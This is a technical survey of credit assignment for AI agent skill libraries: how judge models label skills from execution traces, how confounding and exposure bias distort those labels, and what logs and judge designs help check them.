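# Credit assignment for agent skills: labelling skills as helpful, harmful or neutral from execution traces, and checking the labels

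## Skills, traces and what it means for a skill to have helped

Credit assignment for agent skills means working out which skills in an AI agent's library improve its results. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their output. A skill is a reusable item given to the agent for a task, such as a page of written instructions, a workflow or a function it can call. The skill library is the collection from which a system picks a few skills for each task, and a person or program has to decide which skills stay in it. One common method leaves much of that decision to a second language model, the judge, which reads the record of a finished task and labels each skill helpful, harmful or neutral.

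The choice of skills makes a large difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million publicly shared skills and tested curated ones on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects a model to files and tools). The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. On three of the combinations, agents that first wrote their own skills scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills, partly because the skills contained errors stated confidently and partly because writing them took effort away from the task.

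### One task and its trace

*You Live More Than Once* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSME, a system that builds and prunes a skill library from an agent's past work. One of its training tasks is a conversation about stock trading. The user asks the agent, one request at a time, to show a watchlist, remove the first stock on it, buy 100 Apple shares at the current price, look up the latest order, and cancel that order. The agent has to carry information from one request to the next. It needs the first stock's name to remove it, the current price to place the order, and the order number to look up and cancel the order.

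The trace is the ordered record of the attempt: the prompts, the agent's reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the final state. The outcome is a pass or a fail, which here comes from the benchmark's checker, not the judge.

One skill in HiSME's library covers the fourth request. Its original version was an instruction to look up the order number if an order had just returned one and the user's next message asked about the order without giving a number. On this task the agent made the correct lookup, and the system recorded the skill as helpful. On another task the user asked about an order from some time ago and had not placed one in the current session. The skill pushed the agent towards a lookup that did not apply, and the system recorded it as harmful.

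A system can use such labels to decide whether to keep a skill, rewrite it, restrict it or remove it. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a package of four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a rule for when to stop, and an interface for combining it with other skills. This definition makes the options easy to tell apart. HiSME restricted the order skill by narrowing its condition to cases where the agent had placed an order in the previous turn. It rewrote a different skill, which told the agent to press the brake before starting a car. In a test, the model had pressed the pedal only halfway, so the new procedure gives the exact pedal position. Removal is for skills with harmful labels and too few helpful ones to offset them.

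Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that when the judge labels a skill wrongly, the system may discard useful skills or keep harmful ones for longer. The helpful label on the stock-trading task is uncertain too. The agent looked up the right order when it had the skill, but it might have done so without it. With no skills at all, the same agent passed 58% of the held-out tasks in that benchmark.

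### Two chances of success

To say that a skill helped is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Agents are random to a degree, so the comparison has to be between chances and not between single results. For a task $x$, let $\mu_1(x)$ be the agent's chance of success when the system supplies the skill, and $\mu_0(x)$ its chance when the system withholds the skill and leaves everything else the same (the model, the tools, the other skills, the limits on time and steps). The effect of the skill on that task is

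$$\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x),$$

and its average effect is the mean of this difference over the tasks of interest. A helpful skill has a positive effect, a harmful one a negative effect, and a neutral one an effect near zero. This is the standard definition from the statistics of cause and effect, and Shuyang Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, uses it throughout.

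Shuyang Zhang separates five things that an evaluation might measure: exposure (the agent can see the skill), retrieval (a search ranks it highly), activation (the agent loads or runs it), use (the agent follows it) and outcome. A skill can affect the outcome without passing through all of them. For example, its name and description in the prompt may change what the agent does even if the agent never opens it. The definition here says "supplies" so that the effect includes such side effects, which an operator would want counted when deciding whether to keep the skill.

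A trace records one attempt, made either with the skill or without it, so it gives information about the chance of success in only one of those conditions. Suppose a skill raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% and never spoils an attempt that would have passed. Then only a third of the successes with the skill are due to it, and the pass result doesn't distinguish them from the others. Adding a second attempt without the skill still doesn't establish whether the skill helped or harmed in a particular case. If the chance of success is 50% both with and without the skill, and the two attempts are independent, a quarter of all pairs will show a pass without the skill and a fail with it, even though the skill doesn't change the chance of success.

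The term "credit assignment" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. They define credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

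### What the text of a trace can and cannot settle

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives two results on when such an influence can be recovered. They apply to any single step of an agent's work, including opening a skill.

To estimate a step's effect, an evaluator can restore the exact situation before the step and continue from it twice, once with the step and once with an alternative, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. The average difference in results over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect under that procedure. The exact situation includes the transcript, files, the contents of any outside service, and anything else that could affect the result, so pasting the old conversation back into a model does not by itself restore it.

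The negative result is about text alone. Put in terms of skills, the construction goes like this. A trading service is slow on half of all days, and the log does not record which. The software happens to supply a certain skill on exactly the slow days. Every attempt passes. Two quite different worlds fit this log:

| | Slow days, skill supplied | Normal days, skill withheld | Average effect of the skill |
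|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | pass | pass | unknown |
| World A | would have failed without it | would have passed with it | +50 points |
| World B | would have passed without it | would have failed with it | −50 points |

In world A, the skill prevents failure on every slow day and does no harm on normal days. In world B, it doesn't help on slow days and would cause failure on normal ones. No method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can distinguish the two worlds, however many traces it has, so such a method cannot establish even whether the skill helps or harms.

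This is a worst case, and how often judges err in practice has to be measured. A judge that knows how trading services behave may well guess right most of the time, but its label is then only as good as that knowledge, and cannot be checked against the log. Chenchen Zhang's survey therefore ranks evidence in four tiers: reruns from a restored state; comparisons of logged runs under explicit assumptions; comparisons with a case that a model has imagined; and scores that only predict the outcome. Comparing logged runs requires assuming that, among attempts in the same situation, whether the agent had the skill is unrelated to how the attempt would have gone, and that some attempts had the skill and others did not. The survey counts a judge's verdict as a proxy until someone has calibrated it against real continuations or interventions.

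### One outcome, several skills

An agent usually has several skills in its context, but each attempt produces only one result. If an agent passes 70% of its tasks and a skill with no effect is always in its context, a rule that credits every skill present in a successful attempt will label that skill helpful in 70% of attempts.

*MASkills* (2026), a system for teams of agents, tries to avoid this by having a language model compare what happened when an agent used a skill with what it imagines would have happened otherwise. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) reports a case where that was not enough. The experimenters gave one agent an altered skill that told it to answer only if it could quote the evidence word for word, and otherwise reply "not mentioned". *MASkills* judged each trace on its own, and its estimate of the skill's worth rose from 0.04 to 0.09 to 0.12 over three rounds.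 It kept refining the skill and later merged it with a useful one. A rival method, which compared several attempts at the same question, found the skill active in attempts where the agent had the right evidence and still answered "not mentioned". It removed the skill in the third round. This is a single case, from the paper that proposes the rival method, but the same error can arise with any skill that is present in every attempt, because the skill will also be present in every success.

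A stricter rule gives credit only to skills that the agent demonstrably used. *SkillMAS* (2026) uses this rule and describes it as an "operational attribution rule rather than causal identification". The rule misses any skill that helped or harmed the agent just by being in the prompt.

Skills also interact. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule to verify results, which may be harmless alone but harmful next to another rule that already makes the same check. The verification rule's contribution therefore depends on which other skills are present. Wang, Zhou and colleagues withhold skills at random across many attempts, which averages each skill's effect over many combinations.

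### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Systems retrieve a skill for some tasks and not for others, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Suppose a system supplies a skill on 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and withholds it on 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The skill is mildly harmful on both kinds of task, lowering success from 90% to 85% on easy tasks and from 40% to 35% on hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
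|---|---|---|---|
| With the skill | 68 of 80 (85%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 75 of 100 |
| Without the skill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 |
| Difference in points | −5 | −5 | +25 |

The raw comparison makes a harmful skill look very helpful. If no task had received the skill, 80% of the 100 tasks that did receive it would have succeeded (72 easy ones and 8 hard ones), compared with 50% of the rest. Difficulty alone therefore accounts for a gap of +30 points, and the skill reduces it by 5, which gives the +25 in the log. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The general problem is confounding, in which another factor creates a misleading link between a skill and success. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million tasks with this mix would still show +25.

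Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, found the same pattern in real agents. They gave 17 language models a search function over a small set of written skills, nine for coding and eight for mathematics, and ran every task once with the search function and once without. On a sample of 80 coding problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 did 31.6 points better on problems where it retrieved a skill than on problems where it did not. But on the problems where it retrieved one, it did 9.1 points worse than it did on the same problems without the search function. Across three samples from that benchmark, the two comparisons had opposite signs in 14 of 39 cases. In ten of those, the first comparison made skills look helpful and the second made them look harmful. In the other four it was the reverse, as one would expect if a model retrieves skills mainly when a problem is hard.

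The same-task figures are better evidence than the raw ones, but they do not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the agent chose when to retrieve. Shuyang Zhang points out that if the agent retrieves after an early mistake, the attempts with retrieval were already more likely to fail. Cho and Park do not claim that their estimate is unbiased. Their problems were also short, and they warn against assuming the same numbers for long agent tasks.

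### Help on one task, harm on another

The order-lookup skill in HiSME's library was helpful on one trading task and harmful on another, and this may be common. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy a coffee grinder small enough for a certain countertop. With the full library in its prompt, including a rule about checking Spotify playback, the agent lost track of the size limit and failed. It succeeded when the system withheld that rule and one other. They also saw rules for multi-step purchases lead the agent to use up its step limit on tasks that needed a single action.

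An average effect can hide large differences between tasks. If a skill raises scores by 20 points on half of all tasks and lowers them by 20 on the other half, its average effect is zero, and a system that relies on the average would label it neutral and perhaps delete it. Using the skill only on the tasks where it helps would gain 10 points overall. It is hard to tell which tasks those are, because there is little evidence for any one task. Wang and colleagues put the Spotify rule's average effect at −0.067 and interpret that as consistent harm. But with their design, the standard error could be as high as 0.29 on each task, or about 0.07 on an average of fifteen tasks if the errors are independent, so the measured effect could be noise.

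Topical relevance does not distinguish helpful skill invocations from harmful ones. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) ran the same tasks with and without skills, and measured how closely each invoked skill's description matched the task. Harmful invocations matched about as closely as helpful ones, and more closely than those with no clear effect. A judge that relies on topical relevance will therefore label many harmful invocations as helpful.

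### Success, following and effect

It is easy to confuse whether the task succeeded, whether the agent followed the skill, and whether the skill changed the result. A test shows whether the task succeeded, and a careful reading of the trace largely shows whether the agent followed the skill. Credit labels are supposed to record whether the skill changed the result, and determining that also requires the missing attempt at the same task without the skill.

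Success reflects the agent's ability as much as the skill's usefulness, since a strong agent passes many tasks whatever is in its library. Failure can be just as uninformative about the skill. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, compared traces with and without skills and found failures caused by timeouts, missing software or numerical precision, which a sound skill could not overcome. They also found that opening the skill written for a task did not guarantee a pass, and that agents could pass without opening it because related skills sometimes gave enough support.

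Agents seem to benefit more from a skill when they follow it well. *Skill-Use* (2026) scored how well agents followed the target skill in 779 runs where they had triggered it, and compared each run with one on the same task without the skill library. Agents did worse than with no skill when they scored below about 0.5, and better when they scored above it. The proposed explanation is that an agent that starts the skill's method but doesn't carry it through gets neither the skill's result nor the one it would have reached on its own. This is plausible, but the score comes from the same run whose result it is meant to explain, so a run that fails for an unrelated reason would also score low.

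The reverse case, in which a skill seems to hurt, is harder to label from traces. Cho and Park had a language model examine 85 attempts in which an agent retrieved a skill and failed a problem it had solved without skills. The most common finding was that the answer showed no clear sign of the skill. When they replaced the skills with uninformative filler text, the two models they tested still did worse than without retrieval, by 10.2 and 5.0 points. The extra text may have distracted the agents, and some of the 85 failures may have been bad luck. In either case, a judge would often find no step at which the skill did harm.

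## Recording which skills an agent saw and used

Credit assignment starts from a log of which skills the agent had available, what it did with them and how the attempt ended. Some of this information is impossible to reconstruct later, such as the chance that the system would have left a skill out.

### From the library to the agent's actions

Agent software commonly shows the agent only each skill's name and description. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of how reliably agents open skills, explains that the agent uses these to judge whether a skill is relevant, and that the full text loads only if the agent decides to open it. An agent may be shown a skill but never open it, so the log should record each stage separately, with the step at which it happened.

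| Stage | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| Retrieved | A search returned the skill, at a certain rank |
| In context | The prompt contained its name and description, or its full text |
| Opened | The agent loaded or read the full text |
| Called or acted on | The agent ran the skill's function, or took a step that its text prescribes |

Software can automatically record whether a skill was retrieved, placed in the agent's context or opened. Deciding whether the agent acted on the skill's written instructions usually takes judgement, and that judgement should not depend on whether the attempt succeeded. For this reason, Cho and Park used a labelling model that was shown neither the test results nor the answer produced without skills when it labelled how agents had used a retrieved skill.

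The log needs separate version numbers for a skill's text and its description, because the description can affect whether the agent opens the skill, and better text makes no difference if the agent never reads it. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested skills that automatic optimisers had revised. One optimiser had left the description unchanged, and the agent opened its skill in none of 75 episodes. Another had rewritten the description, and the agent opened that skill in 60 of 75.

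Whether an agent opens a skill also depends on the prompt. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), explicitly telling agents to use the supplied skill raised the average share of runs in which they read it to 94%. Results also depend on who chose the skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) runs each task with no skills, with skills picked by a person, and with skills that the agent software picks from a library. It treats the gap between the last two conditions as the loss from having to find the right skill. If a log didn't record the prompt and who chose the skill, a sound skill that agents rarely find would look like a poor one.

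### The conditions of the attempt

The log should name the exact model. Jiang and colleagues lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex partway through their work and used GPT-5.4 for their retrieval experiment. They therefore do not compare absolute scores from that experiment with those from earlier ones.

The outcome field should distinguish a failed test from a missing result. Jiang and colleagues count both as failures. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that selects skills before a task and revises them afterwards, reruns an attempt up to three times if the sandbox or an outside service breaks, and analyses only the final attempt. Both choices are reasonable, but if a skill crashes the sandbox, dropping the earlier attempts hides the harm.

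Token use, delay and cost are easy to leave out of the record. *SkillMAS* lists incomplete records of all three among its limitations, and Jiang and colleagues could compare token use on only 83 tasks because some of their runs with skills lacked the data.

The least familiar field is the probability with which the system supplied the skill. The previous section described a harmful skill that appeared to add 25 points because the system supplied it mostly on easy tasks. Suppose the system had made that choice at random, with a probability of 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. An analyst can then weight each attempt by 1 divided by the probability of the condition it received, with or without the skill. With the skill, the 68 easy successes count as 85 and the 7 hard ones as 35, for a total of 120 out of 200, or 60%. Without it, the 18 easy successes count as 90 and the 32 hard ones as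 40, for a total of 130 out of 200, or 65%. The difference is −5 points, which is the true effect, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing which tasks were easy. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It fails if the system always supplies the skill on some kind of task, because there are then no attempts without the skill to compare against.

The log must also record which skills the system actually installed. SkillsVote normally installs a few selected skills, but if the selection step keeps failing, it installs every candidate, so a record of the intended selection would be wrong for those attempts.

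### Credit for exposure or credit for use

With these records, a system can credit every skill that was in the agent's context or only those the agent used. SkillMAS does the latter. It counts a skill as used if the agent invoked it by name, or if the trace matches the skill's conditions and steps. It then updates a running utility $Q$ for that skill on that type of task:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{1+N}\,(R - Q),$$

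where $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $N$ is the number of earlier updates. After a pass, a fail and two more passes, $Q$ goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. It is simply the share of successes among the attempts that used the skill.

*SkillMAS* thus avoids crediting skills that the system retrieved but didn't use, but it does not estimate the chance of success without the skill. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the initial system passed 5 of 18 tasks that involved examining an object and 27 of 31 that involved cleaning one and putting it away. A skill with no effect would approach a utility of about 0.28 on the first type and 0.87 on the second. *SkillMAS* keeps a separate utility for each task type, so it does not compare those two numbers, but neither measures the skill's effect.

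### Harm from skills the agent never opened

A rule that assigns credit only to skills the agent used will miss skills that do harm by distracting it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) gave agents ten tasks with the relevant skills placed among 1,000 irrelevant ones. In 62.2% of runs, the agent opened no skill at all. When the experimenters replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length, the figure fell to 23.6%. The prompt was still about as long, so most of the problem came from the content of the replaced text. When a run fails without the agent opening any skill, the rule assigns no blame to any of the 1,000 irrelevant skills.

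Harmful skills often look correct. *SkillCoach* (2026) found that near-duplicates of the correct skill, such as another version of the same compliance checker, did more damage than unrelated skills. The log therefore has to list everything in the context.

Liu and colleagues measured how exposure to skills affects results on the 30 hard tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, by comparing each task's score with and without skills. When the agent could see a whole library that the system had built as it worked, gains on some tasks raised the average by 3.3 points and losses on others lowered it by 6.7. When the system first selected a few skills for each task, the gains and losses were 6.0 points each. These results don't separate distraction from bad advice, since an agent that sees more skills also opens more wrong ones. Separating them would require a condition in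 which the agent sees skill names and descriptions but cannot open any skills. Shuyang Zhang criticises an earlier study of harmful skills for lacking such a condition.

SkillMAS reports a similar result. Its original team of agents passed 92 of 134 tasks when given the final skill library, and 102 with its original skills. The gap is about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it is weak evidence that the larger library overloaded the team.

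An operator should therefore record both exposure and use. Exposure data is right for deciding whether to keep a skill, because it includes the effect of any distraction the skill causes. Use data is better for repairing a skill, because it shows which instructions the agent followed before it failed.

### Splitting the trace into subtasks

A skill may guide the agent in one part of a long trace and play no part in another. SkillsVote splits the trace into subtasks, each with one goal, one main source for the verdict and at most one linked skill. A new subtask begins only when one of these changes. For example, building a web page that runs and making it look better are separate subtasks, because a program can check whether the page runs but only a person can judge whether it looks better.

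After the test has run, the system reopens the agent's own session and asks it to write the breakdown. Liu and colleagues do this because commercial models often encrypt their reasoning, which a separate judge could not read. The price is that the agent assesses its own work. For each subtask it names the source of the verdict (the environment, a human or unknown) and chooses one of eleven categories:

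| Result | Categories |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent saw no skill; it viewed a skill but did not use it; it used a skill and also had to explore |
| Failure | The cause was the skill; the agent; the local environment; an outside service; an environment of unclear kind |
| Uncertain | Only a human could judge; the signals were inconclusive; there was no signal |

It also cites the lines of the skill that it relied on. Only successes with a reusable discovery can change the library.

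The category for skills that the agent viewed but did not use prevents the common error of crediting those skills for a success. The list has no category for a success in which the skill was enough by itself, which is the case credit assignment most needs to count, or for a success despite a bad skill. This is because SkillsVote looks for new lessons to write into skills, and a skill that already works provides none.

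One published example shows how hard the sorting is. The system gave an agent a skill for setting up the Apache web server, along with a note that recommended checking the result with a live request. The agent followed the skill, found that the usual command for starting the server was missing, and used another. The system recorded this as a skill used with extra exploration and added the alternative command to the skill. The final subtask was to verify the site, partly with live requests. The system labelled that subtask as one where the agent had seen no skill, even though the agent had read the skill earlier in the same attempt and the note had recommended a live request.

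In six comparisons, SkillsVote raised an agent's overall score by 0.9 to 2.7 points over the same agent without skills. Those gains come from the whole system, including its selection step, so they do not establish that the labels are right.

### Which instructions came into play

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) tracks the individual instructions in a skill. It rewrites the skill as a list of rules of the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do this". One rule is that when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas. If the agent never adds such values, the rule is not covered, even if the agent loaded the skill. If it does add them, the rule passes if the agent used formulas and fails otherwise.

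Five combinations of agent and model covered, on average, between 38.66% and 45.51% of the rules in the 202 skills attached to *SkillsBench* tasks. A helpful label for a whole skill may therefore rest on less than half of its content. The language model that judged coverage agreed with human labels on 88.58% of 359 sampled cases when deciding only whether a rule was covered, and on 81.89% when also choosing between pass and fail. Two humans agreed with each other on 98.05% and 95.54%, respectively.

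A pass is still weaker evidence of skill use than it seems. Coverage depends on whether the situation the rule applies to arose, so an agent that always uses Excel formulas would pass the rule without opening the skill.

### When agents open almost everything

Jiang and colleagues tested how the size of a skill library affects which skills agents use. They gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the one annotated as right for the task, then extracted from each trace which skills the agent had inspected or invoked. Averaged over two agents, precision (the share of those skills that were the annotated one) fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100, while task success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%.

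Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which counts a related skill that helped as an error and gives zero to an attempt that opened nothing. With 100 skills, the agents still touched the annotated one in 54% to 74% of attempts, depending on the agent and the pool, so they had not simply stopped looking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro must have touched almost the entire pool of skills in nearly every attempt where it touched the right one, perhaps by searching every skill file at once. The paper's other results imply that each task has one annotated skill, so an attempt that touched that skill and 99 others would score 1%. Gemini averaged 0.7% over all attempts and touched the right skill in about two thirds of them, so its average for those attempts was about 1.1%.

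If opening a skill counts as use, credit based on use becomes credit for exposure. Gemini passed about 37% of tasks with the largest pools, so the running utility of almost every skill, good or bad, would settle near 0.37. A skill should count as used only if the agent takes an action it prescribes. Even this is imperfect, because an agent that always runs the tests will match any skill that tells it to run them.

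Every pool contained skills, so the success rate may have stayed stable because skills made little difference to these tasks at any pool size. The stable rate therefore does not show that the extra skills were harmless or that related skills substituted for the right one.

### An example log entry

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared standard for naming the fields in agent traces, still has the status "Development", so field names may change. The invented entry below uses plain names and describes one attempt at the stock-trading task from the previous section. It includes a skill that the system retrieved and then randomly withheld, because attempts with a skill are compared against attempts without it. The agent opened the watchlist skill but followed none of its instructions.

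```json
{
  "attempt": "trading-17-run-3",
  "task_type": "order management",
  "model": "agent-model-2026-11-03",
  "harness": "2.4.1",
  "told_to_use_skills": false,
  "skills": [
    {"id": "order-lookup", "text_version": 4, "description_version": 2,
     "retrieved_rank": 1, "p_supplied": 0.8, "supplied": true,
     "in_context_step": 0, "opened_step": 9, "acted_on_step": 10,
     "evidence": "looked up the order number returned at step 8"},
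    {"id": "watchlist-edit", "text_version": 1, "description_version": 1,
     "retrieved_rank": 2, "p_supplied": 0.8, "supplied": true,
     "in_context_step": 0, "opened_step": 2, "acted_on_step": null,
     "evidence": null},
    {"id": "price-check", "text_version": 3, "description_version": 3,
     "retrieved_rank": 3, "p_supplied": 0.8, "supplied": false,
     "in_context_step": null, "opened_step": null, "acted_on_step": null,
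     "evidence": null}
  ],
  "outcome": {"result": "pass", "source": "benchmark checker", "retries": 0},
  "cost": {"input_tokens": 48200, "output_tokens": 3100, "seconds": 94}
}
```

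## Asking a language model to label each skill

The log entry above shows that the agent acted on the order-lookup skill and that the attempt passed, but not whether the skill affected the result. A common next step is to give the trace to a judge and ask it for a credit label.

### The labelling step in HiSME

After each task, HiSME's judge receives the trace, the benchmark's score and the exposed skills. These include every skill the system retrieved or put in the prompt, and any the agent visibly used. The judge labels each skill helpful, harmful, neutral or uncertain. The system then updates six counts for the skill: its exposures, its uses and the number of times it has received each label.

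In HiSME, a language model also writes a set of tests for each skill, and a label may result in a new short test built from the part of the trace that concerns the skill. For the stock-trading conversation, that could be the order and the lookup that follows it. A label or a failed test can trigger another model call, the refiner, which rewrites the skill. The new version must pass the tests before the system releases it, and its counts start at zero. The reset discards evidence, but it means that every label refers to the text the agent had.

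Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the agent and the judge. The judge also assessed the library at several points in training, and labelled more skills helpful and fewer harmful over time. This is weak evidence because the system had been removing and rewriting skills based on the same judge's labels, so a consistent bias in the judge could produce the same trend. The pass rate on held-out tasks, which doesn't depend on the judge, also rose, but it measures how well the whole library works, not the accuracy of any label.

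### A correction from a label and a correction from a test

HiSME wrote the order-lookup skill after finding several trading conversations in which the agent placed an order and needed its number in the next turn. According to the explanation recorded with the harmful label, the skill biased the agent towards a confirmation procedure that did not apply to the remembered order. The refiner narrowed the condition and added that a mention of a past order is not enough to trigger the skill.

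The correction based on this label seems sensible. But the original text already restricted the skill to the turn right after an order, so the agent should not have applied it in that conversation. Either the agent misread a sound condition or the condition was too easy to overlook, and "harmful" covers both. SkillsVote uses separate labels, blaming the skill when its instructions are ambiguous and the agent when it misunderstands clear ones. The case history also includes no attempt at the same task without the skill, and an agent that hears about an old order might try to look it up anyway.

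The first version of the brake skill earned positive credit because pressing the brake first matched the traces in which the engine started correctly. The half-pressed pedal showed up only in a maintenance test. The new version gives the exact pedal position and includes an instruction to skip the step if the pedal is already there.

The labels had not revealed the missing pedal position, presumably because the agent had supplied the right one itself in the traces the judge read. More such traces would only have added helpful labels. A test can create a situation that has not yet come up in real use. But HiSME's tests mainly check whether a skill works as described, so a skill could pass them all and still distract agents in conversations where it isn't relevant.

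Labels in HiSME also influence which skills the system writes later. A model periodically reads a sample of skills with their labels and writes up to five rules for each of the roles that create or revise skills. One skill, which advised the agent to keep its support messages short, received a harmful label because its advice had "likely blocked a required support call". This case became part of the evidence for a rule against turning stylistic preferences into skills. The rule may be a good one, but this part of its evidence is a guess about a single attempt.

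### Votes, counters and written critiques

Letting a model vote on stored advice predates agent skills. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had a model maintain a list of general insights drawn from an agent's past attempts. The model looked at a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or at several successes on different tasks, and could add, edit, upvote or downvote insights. A new insight started with a score of two. An upvote or an edit added one, a downvote subtracted one, and the system deleted any insight whose score reached zero. The model's instructions were to upvote an insight that was strongly relevant to the task and to downvote one that contradicted or duplicated another. ExpeL collected all the attempts before it wrote any insights, so the agent had not used the insights in those attempts, and the votes could measure relevance and agreement but not the insights'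 effect on the agent's performance.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to credit labels. Its system, ACE, gives the agent a playbook of short entries, such as a strategy or a common mistake. Each entry has one counter for the times a model has marked it helpful and another for the times a model has marked it harmful. After an attempt, a model in the role of "Reflector" diagnoses what went wrong and tags the entries helpful, harmful or neutral in a single call.

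The details of this design affect what the counters mean. Neutral tags are not counted, so an entry with three helpful tags and one harmful tag may have been in the playbook for four attempts or for four hundred. On financial tasks, the Reflector receives only the entries that the agent listed as relevant, which excludes any entry that distracted the agent without its noticing. The prompt for those tasks begins with a question about why the reasoning went wrong, which encourages the Reflector to look for faults even after a correct answer. The published prompt for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, includes an instruction to tag every entry, but its output format has no field for the tags.

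ACE can still outperform the base model when some of the Reflector's advice is bad. On FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial documents, the base model scored 70.7% and ACE scored 78.3%. When the experimenters told the Reflector to give harmful advice at every fifth step, ACE still scored 76.1%, but harmful advice at every step lowered its score to 66.7%. The Reflector also supplies the lessons that go into the playbook, so these scores depend on the quality of the lessons at least as much as on the quality of the tags.

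*MASkills* uses written critiques instead of fixed labels. Its agents open skills through explicit tool calls, so the log records when each one was opened. For each opened skill, the critic compares the agents' attempt with an imagined one and might conclude that the skill helped the agents coordinate, was redundant, caused a failure, or should be broader or narrower. The critic also writes a remainder for each agent, which covers whatever no skill explains. Without a remainder, a judge would have to attribute the whole result to the skills it was given. If a team fails because nobody checked a date, and no skill concerns dates, the failure goes in the remainder and may be a reason to write a new skill.

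A critique is more useful than a label for rewriting a skill, but it cannot be counted or compared directly with a measured effect. *MASkills* describes critiques as noisy and often contradictory from one attempt to the next, so it merges those from a batch of attempts, carries earlier suggestions forward, and rejects an edit if performance on separate validation tasks falls by more than a set tolerance. On LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, the full system scored 17.2 on questions that combine several facts. It scored 14.2 without the critiques of individual skills and 6.6 without the validation step. These results have no error margins, but they suggest that the critic's advice is useful mainly when something else checks the resulting edits.

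A judge can also work from runs with and without the skill. The diagnosing prompt in *SkillBrew* (2026) covers one skill and lists episodes that the system reran with only that skill removed. The judge decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. *SkillBrew* instructs it not to treat a few harmful cases scattered across a large neutral sample as a pattern, which is sensible because a single pair of runs can differ by luck. HiSME, by contrast, cites one harmful case as its reason for narrowing the order skill.

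### What to show the judge

Telling the judge the outcome and hiding it both have drawbacks. A judge that isn't told whether the task succeeded has to work it out, and judges are poor at this. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) hid the test results from three leading models and asked them whether agents with skills had completed their tasks. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, was between 0.478 and 0.586, where guessing would give 0.5. Their most common error was accepting a failed attempt that looked plausible. A judge that is wrong about the result is likely to be wrong about which skill produced it too.

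Zhang and colleagues compared versions of ACE in which the Reflector could and could not see correct answers:

| Task, with the playbook built in advance | No playbook | Answers hidden | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 70.7 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| AppWorld (average score) | 42.4 | 57.2 | 59.4 |

Hiding the answers removed nearly all the benefit on FiNER but little of it on AppWorld. This is probably because AppWorld agents run code, and the resulting errors and outputs give the Reflector much of the information it needs. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, lower than with no playbook.

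Knowing the outcome can distort a judge's label, which is the argument for hiding it. A judge that knows the attempt passed can find a reason to label almost any skill in the prompt as helpful. A reference solution, which ACE's Reflector receives on AppWorld, can also distort the label, because a skill that agrees with the solution looks helpful even if the agent would have done the same thing without it.

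A compromise is to use two calls. In the first, the judge records which instructions the agent followed and at which steps, without seeing the outcome. In the second, it receives that record and the outcome, and assigns the labels. This adds a call for each trace. If that is too expensive, it is better to show the outcome and warn the judge against reading too much into it. Liu and colleagues give their judge the number of tests passed and failed, and tell it to treat this as a verdict on the whole task, not on any one part. They also add a useful consistency rule that the judge may not mark every part of a failed task as a success.

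### One skill at a time or all together

ACE and HiSME label all the relevant skills together. This takes less compute than judging each skill separately, and it lets the judge weigh rival explanations. If two skills both tell the agent to verify its result, a judge that sees them together can recognise that either might have been enough, whereas a judge that sees them separately may give both full credit for the same step. However, the judge may assess each skill less carefully when the list is long. *Skill-Use* instead asks one yes-or-no question about one rule of one skill at a time.

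For a trace of 50,000 tokens and eight skills, a judge that labels each skill in a separate call must read about 400,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 in a single call. The difference in price can be much smaller, because providers charge less for the opening text of a prompt if the model has recently processed it. The trace should therefore come first and the skill last. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with its long playbook, 92% of the input tokens were cached in this way, which cut the input cost by 83%.

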